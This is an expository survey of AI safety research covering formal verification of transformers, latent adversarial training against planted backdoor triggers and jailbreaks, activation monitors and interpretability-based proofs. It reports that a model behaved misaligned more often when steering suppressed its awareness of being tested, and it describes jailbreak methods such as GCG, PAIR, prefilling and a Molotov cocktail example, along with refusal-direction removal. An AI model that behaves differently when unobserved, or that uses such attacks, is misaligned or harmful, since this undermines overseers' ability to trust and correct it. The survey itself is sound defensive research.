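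A simpler defence would give all similar words the same vector, so that swapping one for another would have no effect. Jia and colleagues found that this would destroy too much information. Because similarity links words in chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The networks were tiny by current standards. The review classifiers averaged their word representations and passed the average through a network with 100 hidden values. A recurrent network, which reads one word after another, did worse than the convolutional one and certified 63.0 per cent. Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds loosen along its long chain of computation. With interval training, the convolutional network reached only 86 per cent accuracy on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. This suggests that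 interval training may scale poorly, although better optimisation or tighter bounds might change that.

### Products of uncertain numbers

One of the networks for sentence pairs used attention, the central operation in a transformer, and had a certified accuracy of 72.4 per cent. So intervals can pass through attention in a small network, but a transformer repeats attention in every layer, and each repetition can widen the intervals considerably.

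A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a list of numbers. From these it computes a query $q$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each token. The token with query $q$ then collects information from all the others:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. The middle step, called softmax, turns the scores $s_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

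In the image classifiers, a layer multiplied each uncertain activation by a fixed weight. An attention score multiplies the entries of the query by those of the key, and a change to the text can alter both. Jia and colleagues bound each product by trying the four combinations of lower and upper limits, then add up the bounds.

Suppose $d$ is 64, there are two tokens to attend to, and every number in the query and in both keys lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product then lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and each score between 6.48 and 9.68. To find the largest weight the first token can have, IBP gives it the highest score and the other token the lowest. The scores differ by 3.2, so the weight is

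$$\frac{e^{3.2}}{e^{3.2} + 1} \approx 0.96.$$

An uncertainty of 10 per cent in the activations leaves the attention weight almost unconstrained, between 0.04 and 0.96. Part of this range comes from looseness in the bound, because the adversary used a query of 1.1 for the first score and 0.9 for the second. If both scores use the same query, they can differ by at most 1.76, and the weight stays between 0.15 and 0.85.

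Linear relaxation recovers the correct difference. Neither $(1.1 - q)(k_1 - 0.9)$ nor $(q - 0.9)(k_2 - 0.9)$ can be negative, where $q$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ now stand for single numbers in the lists. Multiplying out gives

$$q k_1 \le 1.1\,k_1 + 0.9\,q - 0.99, \qquad q k_2 \ge 0.9\,k_2 + 0.9\,q - 0.81.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the two terms in $q$. The remainder is at most 0.22 for each of the 64 numbers, so the total after division by 8 is at most 1.76. But the same kind of inequality is too loose when a number is multiplied by itself. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $x^2$ cannot be negative, yet the inequalities allow a value of −1 at $x = 0$.

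The tighter method also needs much more computation than IBP, because it runs a separate backward pass to tighten the limits of each hidden neuron. With 4,096 activations per token and an input of 1,000 tokens, a single transformer layer has about four million such neurons.

### Sums and averages that intervals ignore

The attention weights always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic drops this constraint. In the example, the bounds allow both weights to be 0.96 at once. If both tokens have the value 1, the true output is 1 whatever the weights are, but the computed interval runs from about 0.08 to 1.92.

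More tokens make this worse. Suppose each of $n$ scores can move up or down by up to $s$ from a common centre. When $n$ is large, the upper limits of the weights add up to about $e^{2s}$ and the lower limits to about $e^{-2s}$. For $s = 1.6$, roughly the uncertainty in the example, the adversary can multiply or divide the total attention by 24. The next layer starts from these intervals, and they keep widening with depth, which is already a problem in ordinary networks.

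Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, subtracts the average of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. With only two activations $a > b$, the result is always 1 and −1. Let $a$ lie between 2 and 4 and $b$ between −4 and −2. IBP bounds each step separately, putting the average between −1 and 1, the distance of $a$ from it between 1 and 5, and the standard deviation between 1 and 5. It therefore bounds the quotient for $a$ between 0.2 and 5, although the true value is always 1. If the intervals for $a$ and $b$ overlapped, the standard deviation could be zero, and the quotient would have no upper limit without the small constant that implementations add to the divisor.

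### Discrete text and generated text

Jia and colleagues could keep their boxes small because each word had only a few substitutes. A safety specification would have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{4699}$ prompts of 1,000 words. A box around the whole vocabulary at every position would cover them all, but it would hold no information about the prompt's content, and the model would also have to behave acceptably on all the points between words. Splitting the region is slow, because fixing the first word gives 50,000 smaller regions and fixing the first two gives 2.5 billion.

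A text is easier to certify when only a few words may change, provided the method keeps track of how many have changed. Suppose a linear relaxation bounds a wrong label's lead by a sum with one term per position. If the adversary may change three words, we compute the most it can gain at each position and add the three largest gains. Plain intervals can't use this restriction because the box at each position has the same size whether or not the other words have changed.

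Generating text adds a loop, because a language model chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. If the bounds prove that the model chooses the same token for every input in the attack set, the next step starts from a known token. Otherwise the next attack set has to include every token the model might have chosen. Two candidates at each of 100 steps give about $10^{30}$ continuations. A box around the candidates avoids enumerating the continuations, but its width then affects every later step through attention. Most systems also pick tokens partly at random, so even a single prompt leads to many continuations. In 2019 Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for tasks such as translation, where the network outputs a sequence.

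The specification also becomes harder to write, because comparing two scores can't define whether a paragraph is harmful. One could train a second network to detect harmful paragraphs and propagate the bounds through both networks, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that second network.

### Transformers in the 2025 verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, shows what general-purpose verifiers attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks, or sets of tasks. Each task consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

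The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with case splitting. Its library auto_LiRPA computes linear bounds for many architectures, including transformers, and a component called GenBaB extends the splitting to nonlinear functions other than ReLU. This extension matters for attention, which uses products and exponentials. Splitting a ReLU once removes its relaxation error, but products and exponentials remain curved on every piece, so splitting can only shrink their error. PyRAT, which came third, also handles transformers, but its developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

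The benchmark devoted to transformers, ViT, contains two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify images by cutting them into patches and treating the patches as tokens. One has two layers and divides a CIFAR-10 photograph into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. The designers, who also built α,β-CROWN, kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by a constant once training is over. The networks classify about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

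A verifier must prove that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel value alters the label. Only the teams behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered this benchmark. The designers removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample and images that a simple linear method could easily verify, so scores are not certified accuracies. They then kept 100 images per network, with 100 seconds for each. The benchmark therefore tests progress on the hard cases. It is a weak test of soundness, because a counterexample would seldom expose a faulty verifier that declared every image safe.

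Other benchmarks contain far larger networks, but network size alone is a poor predictor of a benchmark's difficulty. The table gives five examples from the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Uncertain inputs | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | Prove that the controller is stable |
| safeNLP | Fully connected | About 4,000 | 30 | Classify sentences |
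| ViT | Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Keep an image's label unchanged |
| cGAN | Image generators, some with vision transformers | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Draw a vehicle at the requested distance |
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional | 138 million | About 150,000 | Keep an image's label unchanged |

The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but the adversary controls only five numbers. Cutting each number's range into ten pieces gives 100,000 small boxes, which a verifier can examine one by one. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph would give about $10^{925}$ boxes. The specifications for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, range from changes to one pixel to changes to all of them, so a proof about the network doesn't necessarily cover changes to every pixel at once. The generator benchmark also uses a second network to estimate the distance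 of the vehicle in the generated image, and a proof applies to that estimate.

The only language task uses a network with about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 numbers as input. A proof about the network does not cover the step that turns a sentence into those numbers, because that step happens outside the network.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as the larger ViT network. The attack set for Llama would consist of long texts instead of slightly altered photographs.

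NNV, which came fifth, used a statistical method called conformal prediction for networks that were too large for its exact methods. Conformal prediction uses random samples to derive a limit that further samples from the same source will rarely exceed. It scales better, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. For the 64-input neuron that fires on a single input, the limit would almost certainly be zero. That would be correct for random inputs but would give no protection against someone who knew the trigger.

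### The 2024 exchange over intervals

Advocates of formal proof have aimed much higher than these benchmarks. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people. They expected this to become feasible soon, with AI doing much of the work of verifying systems and understanding neural networks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) described a broader family of such approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

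*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines three parts that the family's designs share. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a certificate that others can check.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) discussed possible projects, including a library of the standard machine learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce it with non-trivial bounds. He argued that the computation is hard to model because graphics processors do not always give the same result twice and number formats vary.

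The cause is rounding. In an 8-bit format with four significant binary digits, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are two apart, so 16 + 1 rounds back to 16. Adding sixteen ones to 16 one at a time therefore gives 16, while adding the ones together first gives 32. A processor that varies the order of a sum can change the answer. Practical systems usually keep running sums in a finer format, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

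Omohundro did not see this as an obstacle. A proof only needs to bound what the hardware might do, not predict it exactly, and the number formats are precisely defined. He suggested using intervals guaranteed to contain the true values and proving that the output interval does not overlap the unsafe region.

Another commenter replied that on a model such as Llama 3 405B, run with 8-bit numbers, the intervals would blow up until the bounds were too wide to be informative. As evidence, the commenter cited large blow-ups on tiny models trained for toy tasks. This evidence is indirect, because the commenter attributes those blow-ups to weights that implement the intended algorithm imperfectly, not to rounding. But the examples support the wider claim that interval bounds are loose, which is consistent with the arithmetic of attention and the growth of intervals in deep networks.

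The commenter also made the stronger claim that an adversary who controlled the rounding, for instance by choosing the order in which the processor adds numbers, could steer the model into dangerous behaviour. If so, tighter bounds would remove looseness but not this problem, because the specification would be false for that attack set and no method could prove it. Developers would have to assume that rounding is not hostile, which the commenter considers reasonable. The exchange contains no experiment on how far hostile rounding could steer a large model.

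Omohundro had similarly distinguished uncertainty that an adversary cannot influence, for which ordinary probability is enough, from uncertainty that it can influence, which needs worst-case treatment. Treating rounding as random would shrink the attack set. It would also make the certificate probabilistic, with an error rate that depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the hardware.

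Omohundro conceded that simple intervals can grow very wide. He listed the known remedies, tracking correlations between variables and splitting the input range, and expected advanced AI theorem provers to find accurate bounds. The other commenter agreed that plain intervals can be improved on, but doubted that they could be improved much without a steep rise in computing time, since tracking all possible correlations takes exponential time. Neither tested a method on a large model, and the transformers later included in the 2025 competition were too small to settle the disagreement about large models.

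### Verifying the program instead of the model

Omohundro then wrote that bounding the behaviour of a transformer might not be a fruitful approach at all. He proposed instead requiring the AI to write a program, a control policy or a simple network for the situation at hand, and to prove that the result meets the safety requirements. An AI that cannot do this has, in his words, "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

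Requiring an AI to supply a proof with each program it writes would avoid every obstacle that attention and generation create, because the verifier would never analyze the model. It would also work against hidden triggers, without anyone needing to know what they are. A model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would still have to supply a valid proof for its program. The AI would have the harder task, since finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one.

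The other commenter called the proposal "near certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to all potentially dangerous uses, even with a massive effort to improve verification. That condition matters because some uses are much harder to specify than others. The specification for a sorting program is short, since the output must only contain the same items in ascending order. Advice to a minister or an email to a laboratory has no comparable specification, though either could do harm. Developers who accepted only proven outputs would have to give up such uses, while less strict competitors could still offer them.

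Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, although he supports the research as one approach among several. He raised a related objection, arguing that safety depends on a system's social and technical surroundings, and he saw serious difficulties in defining both the world model and the specification. As an exercise, he asked what both would look like for a biology laboratory if they had to block dangerous outcomes but allow legitimate research.

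Verifiers can prove properties of some small controllers, but the proofs depend on a model of the world. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark of 2025, the verifier has to prove that a controller, the kind of object Omohundro had in mind, keeps a simulated drone stable. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and someone still has to show that the real drone moves the same way. According to its developers, a technique that α,β-CROWN added in 2025 more than halved the size of such stability problems and the running time.

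The project list also contained a physical test, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it a compact crux for the whole approach and bet up to $10,000 that it would not succeed. A *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* co-author accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. To win, the co-author needs at least three manufactured locks and a public, formally verified design that allows at least a thousand different keys, all by the end of 2026. Experts must then have tried and failed to pick one of the locks by the end of 2027.

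Even here, the specification was a problem. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro answered that any security proof holds only against a stated class of attackers. He proposed separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the right key from the accessible part.

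The co-author had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months but saw none, and later put the chance of winning below 10 per cent. The co-author did not concede, because AI tools might still speed up the work. The lock needs a model of the physics and a manufacturer, neither of which a proof about software requires, so its slow progress is better evidence about physical systems than about verified code. Goldhaber and Omohundro had expected software verification to progress faster. In 2024 they thought that within two years an AI tool might turn a list of requirements into a formally verified program in an afternoon.

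## Experiments with perturbed activations

Researchers have run latent adversarial training (LAT) on language models roughly 100,000 times the size of the transformers in the 2025 verification competition. This is feasible because LAT only searches for activations that make a model fail and doesn't have to prove anything.

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed LAT for AI safety as a practical form of Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training. In the proposal, a simple program called the Surgeon edits a model's activations during training. In the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon would only have to find the switch that flips when a factor check succeeds.

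A Surgeon without limits would always win, because it could make any language model write "kill" by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, cap the size of each edit, and restrict it to changing perhaps 10 per cent of the activations in a layer. Later experiments mostly limit the overall size of the perturbation instead.

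### How the training works

Split the network at a chosen layer into an earlier part $f$ and a later part $g$, and let $y$ be a good answer to the prompt $x$. In untargeted LAT, the adversary looks for any perturbation $\delta$ of the activations that makes the good answer less likely:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

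Here $\varepsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation. In targeted LAT, the adversary aims for a specific bad answer $\tilde y$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big).$$

Training then changes the weights so that the model gives the good answer even with $\delta^*$ in place. For example, if the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, the adversary pushes the activations towards "Sure, here's how", and training changes the weights so that the model still refuses.

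*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The adversary perturbs the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24. It takes 16 gradient steps and must keep the perturbation's length below 6.0. The perturbation then stays fixed for four weight updates. The procedure repeats with new prompts, for 500 training steps in all. Many versions also train on ordinary requests without perturbation to keep the model useful.

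### Removing planted triggers

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether untargeted LAT removes failures that don't appear in the training data. They planted triggers in three networks and fine-tuned each on clean data. For comparison, they tried randomly perturbing activations, and adversarial training on the input, which for text meant perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens.

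LAT did best on images. With a ResNet-50 classifier, Casper and colleagues plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. LAT improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68 per cent more than adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68 per cent for triggers that were pasted patches, but only 1.5 per cent for triggers that were natural features of an image. For a text classifier, it was about 1 per cent. LAT also had one more setting to tune, the layer to perturb, which Casper and colleagues chose by trying several.

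In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, the planted triggers were eight keywords, each of which produced a nonsense string. LAT removed them better than embedding perturbations did with one fine-tuning dataset and worse with another. Under some settings, all three methods made a trigger more entrenched, as adversarial training had done in *Sleeper Agents*.

Targeted LAT worked much better in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their five models answered harmful requests helpfully if the prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer of a pair. A separate model scored the answers for safety. With the keyword present, the average score was −9.3 before fine-tuning, −6.3 after DPO alone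 and 1.9 after DPO with LAT.

The keyword may still have some effect, because the LAT models averaged 3.9 without it. The least successful case scored 0.0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. Their adversary didn't have the keyword, but it had examples of harmful text, which showed roughly what behaviour to look for. The developers of a deceptive model might not have even a rough idea of what to look for. Also, nobody had trained these five models to conceal the switch from an adversary that can edit activations.

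### Resisting jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. GCG, a widely used attack, searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, and a single attack can require running the model hundreds of thousands of times. R2D2, an adversarial training method, uses GCG during training, so it takes a great deal of compute.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) trained models on perturbed embeddings, finding each perturbation in ten gradient steps. R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation for a whole training run. They tested their methods on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, their first method reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5 to 17.5 per cent. It reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model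 keeps rewording the request, only from 90 to 77.5 per cent. A variant based on preferences between answers reduced PAIR's success rate to 7.5 per cent.

On Phi-3-mini, the variant stopped all three attacks tested. However, each test used only 40 harmful requests. An attack that fails on all 40 could still have a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, even if future requests come from the same source.

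Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggested that the first can stand in for the second. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma. In conversation, their models and the R2D2 model often reacted to the style of a request. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely.

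Sheshadri and colleagues took refusal training with embedding perturbations and added LAT at four layers. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-chat, in per cent. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

| Training | MMLU | PAIR succeeds | Prefilling succeeds | GCG succeeds | Relative compute |
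|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 45.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 1 |
| R2D2 | 44.1 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 6,558 |
| Refusal training with embedding perturbations | 44.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 9 |
| The same with LAT added | 45.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 9 |

Embedding perturbations account for most of the improvement. The benefit from LAT was larger under a second automatic grader, which counted more attacks as successful. Under that grader, adding LAT to embedding perturbations reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7 to 5.0 per cent.

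On Llama-3-8B, prefilling attacks succeeded in 6.8 per cent of cases after targeted LAT, 13.5 per cent after plain refusal training and 37.5 per cent after untargeted LAT. Targeted LAT reduced the MMLU score from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent, while untargeted LAT left it almost unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke the model trained with targeted LAT by hand, by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and, at the end of the same prompt, how to make one.

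LAT also left knowledge in a model that retraining could recover. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous biology. With LAT added to the training, its score on a biology test fell from 62.5 per cent to 25.0, the level of guessing. After they retrained it on two examples up to 20 times, the score recovered to 43.0 per cent, compared with 50.3 for the model trained without LAT.

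### Attacks that still succeed

A model that resists each attack most of the time may still fail against one of them, so *MixAT* (2025) counts a request as a failure if any of seven attacks succeeds, one of which is simply making the request directly. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded for 90 per cent of harmful requests without any defence, 40 per cent with a publicly released LAT model, and 67.5 per cent when the *MixAT* team repeated the training.

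*MixAT* also proposes a defence, which rewords a harmful request to make it more persuasive and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded request. The table compares this defence with other methods on Zephyr-7B, and all figures are percentages. The third column gives the share of harmless questions answered, in a test where the questions superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless questions answered | MMLU |
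|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 |
| Embedding perturbations | 67.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| LAT, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 97.5 | 93.2 | 55.4 |
| LAT, with ordinary fine-tuning mixed in | 52.5 | 38.4 | 22.9 |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5 | 94.0 | 56.4 |
| *MixAT* | 15.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 |

One LAT model stayed useful but gained almost no protection, and the other did no better than guessing on MMLU. LAT might do better on Zephyr with other settings, since Sheshadri and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size. But a developer would also have to find good settings. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) likewise says that LAT can severely degrade usefulness and needs more than 150,000 training examples.

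Other recent work tries to reduce these drawbacks or widen the protection. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lighter alternative to training all of a model's weights. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed target and reports that this covers a wider range of behaviour without making the model less useful.

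Resistance to one attack on activations doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied Llama-2-7B-chat after LAT at layer 4. They subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones, which gives a "refusal direction", and then removed this direction from the activations at every layer. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, each list of activations $h$ becomes

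$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h).$$

When Abbas and colleagues attacked each model with its own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9 per cent of 520 harmful requests, the original model 20.4 per cent, and a model trained with embedding perturbations 38.1 per cent. The difference between the LAT model and the original is small enough to be due to chance. The LAT model resisted the original model's direction better, but its own direction was the most damaging one for all three models.

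LAT seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions. After training, two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with 54 per cent in the original model. This may make refusal easier to remove by editing activations, which an attacker who can only type prompts cannot do.

### What passing the test proves

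When a model withstands LAT, we learn that one search failed to produce the bad answer. That search started from certain prompts and perturbed certain layers by a limited amount. Suppose an activation $v$ is 10 when a factor check succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the later layers do harm in proportion to $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-5)$. If the adversary starts at $v = 0$ and can change $v$ by at most 4, even a perfect search would find no harmful perturbation. If the limit is 6, a harmful perturbation exists, but the gradient is zero at $v = 0$, so a gradient search that starts there may miss it.

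In 2022, a reader of Jermyn's proposal raised a problem with setting small limits on the Surgeon's edits. If the Surgeon can't change $v$ enough directly, it has to produce the change through many small edits to earlier activations, which could be as hard as factoring RSA-2048. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones. Casper and Sheshadri do this by limiting the length of the whole perturbation, but the limit still has to be large enough, and Casper and colleagues say they found no principled way to set it.

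Training could also make the switch harder to find instead of removing it. Another reader worried that LAT would favour internal workings just obscure enough that the Surgeon couldn't identify them, and someone in the discussion agreed that this could happen. Jermyn thought that LAT could not make a model safe once it had become robustly deceptive, and wanted to apply it from the start of training. All the language model experiments above apply it to models that have already been trained.

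Some of the failures that LAT finds are spurious, because no prompt produces the activations involved. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a result of this kind for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. Under its assumptions, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activations is zero. The main reason is that prompts are countable while activations vary continuously, so prompts reach only isolated points.

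Even if no prompt produces exactly the steered activations, a prompt might still cause the same behaviour, although Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as if none could. A model usually gives the same answer throughout a small region of activations, so a prompt only needs to produce activations close to the steered ones. A prompt might also lead to the same answer through quite different activations. Mishra and colleagues searched three models for prompts that produce activations near the steered ones and found none, but a failed search is no more conclusive here than in adversarial training.

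According to Mishra and colleagues, Anthropic reported almost no unsafe responses from Claude 4.5 in standard tests, but more when it used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. In one trial, the model showed misaligned behaviour 8 per cent of the time. There may be no prompt that reproduces the steered activations exactly, but a real situation that doesn't look like a test could have a similar effect.

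Training against situations that never arise may also make a model less useful. The *MixAT* results for Zephyr are consistent with this. Adding embedding perturbations to the reworded requests reduced the share of requests for which an attack succeeded from 77.5 to 15 per cent, but it also reduced the share of harmless questions answered from 94 to 74 per cent. We can't tell how much of that loss comes from impossible activations and how much from a general tendency to refuse.

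### A proof from a middle layer onwards

We could replace the search over activations with a proof. Choose a region $R$ of activations at a middle layer, and prove that the later layers behave acceptably everywhere in it:

$$g(h) \text{ is acceptable for every } h \in R.$$

While the model runs, a monitor checks whether the activations $f(x)$ lie in $R$, and stops the model if they don't. Every input leads either to acceptable behaviour or to an alarm, and nobody has to bound the earlier layers or describe the possible inputs. None of the LAT experiments above uses such a monitor. TAPS, one of the training methods for image classifiers, also draws a box at a middle layer, but searches the box instead of computing bounds over it.

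In the factor check example, $v$ is 0 on all ordinary text. If $R$ requires $v$ to be 0, interval bound propagation (IBP) immediately proves that $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-5)$ is also 0. When someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, $v$ jumps to 10 and the monitor stops the model. The developers don't need to know the factors or what $v$ stands for.

How much the proof contributes depends on the layer. Just before the output, the proof is easy, but the guarantee then depends almost entirely on the monitor, which acts much like a filter on the model's answers. At an early layer, the proof has to cover most of the network, and interval bounds loosen with every layer they pass through.

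In a language model, the monitor can run again for each new token, so the proof only has to cover one step of generation. But attention combines activations from all the earlier tokens, so $R$ has to constrain all of those activations. The specification also remains a problem, because a single token is rarely harmful by itself.

One obvious way to choose $R$ is to derive it from the weights. A comment on Jermyn's proposal suggests a similar cap on the Surgeon, since $d$ layers of $N$ neurons can't produce activations much above $N^d$ if inputs and weights are around 1. All real activations lie within such limits, so no monitor is needed. But $N^d$, which is the interval bound for a network whose weights are all 1, is about $10^{36}$ for ten layers of 4,096 neurons.

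The other way is to record the activations on a large sample of text and take the smallest box that contains them. Casper and colleagues do something like this when they clip perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch of examples. Such a box is much tighter, but it causes false alarms. If the box comes from $n$ tokens and a new token comes from the same source, each neuron has a chance of at most about $2/(n+1)$ of falling outside its recorded range. With $m$ neurons, the expected number outside is therefore at most about

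$$\frac{2m}{n+1}.$$

For 4,096 neurons and a million recorded tokens, this is 0.008 per token, or about eight such values in a text of 1,000 tokens, so most texts might set off the alarm. Recording a billion tokens would reduce the number to about 0.008 per text. Widening the box would also reduce false alarms, but would make the proof harder.

A box also ignores which values occur together. In the $|x|$ network, it includes the impossible pair $p = q = 1$. If the monitor also checks that $p + q$ is at most 1, it excludes this pair and lowers the upper bound on the output from 2 to 1. No real input in the region sets off the extra check, because at least one of $p$ and $q$ is always 0.

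A layer of 4,096 neurons has about eight million pairs. A monitor could check them all, but the proof would then have to use eight million constraints. A trigger might also depend on three or more neurons, and there are about 11 billion groups of three. Some knowledge of what the neurons represent would help a developer decide which combinations to check.

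## Proofs and estimates built from a network's structure

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about it both shorter and tighter, at least for very small transformers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They applied mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned, to a simple task and turned what they learned into proofs.

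### Proofs about finding the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention layer and no ReLU layers. On average, the models give the correct output for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

Each proof gives a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all these inputs. A program computes the limit from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of one design.

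The model learned a simple algorithm. It attends most to the largest number in the input and copies it, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1, so every number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input contains 30 and 25, the 30 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as the 25.

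The simplest way to use this knowledge is to check fewer inputs. Attention produces a weighted average, so if a model is right on certain simplified inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The simplified inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The steps needed to check them therefore grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the table calls this the "cubic" proof. The shorter proofs also rely on small numbers getting little attention, and they treat all sufficiently small numbers as if they were the most harmful one. The table gives averages over the 151 models. The unexplained dimensions are the free values that a proof leaves open, so a smaller number means the proof uses more knowledge of the mechanism.

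| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper bound on the attention scores | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

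In all the proofs except brute force, a relaxed adversary sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the worst values for the model. The averaging step removes one of this adversary's freedoms. Consider the minimum of $f + g$, where $f = y$ and $g = -y + z$, with $y$ between −10 and 10 and $z$ between −1 and 1. The two $y$ terms cancel, so the true minimum is −1. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately gives −10 and −11, a total of −21, because the adversary uses a different $y$ in each. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a loose bound on the $|x|$ network for the same reason.

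Someone who knows that $g$ depends mostly on $y$ can average it over $z$, which leaves $-y$, and move the $-y$ into the first term. The first term is then $y - y = 0$ and the second is $z$, so minimising them separately gives the correct −1. In the transformers, this step raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same number of operations. Gross and colleagues knew where to apply it because they had interpreted the model and found which parts barely vary.

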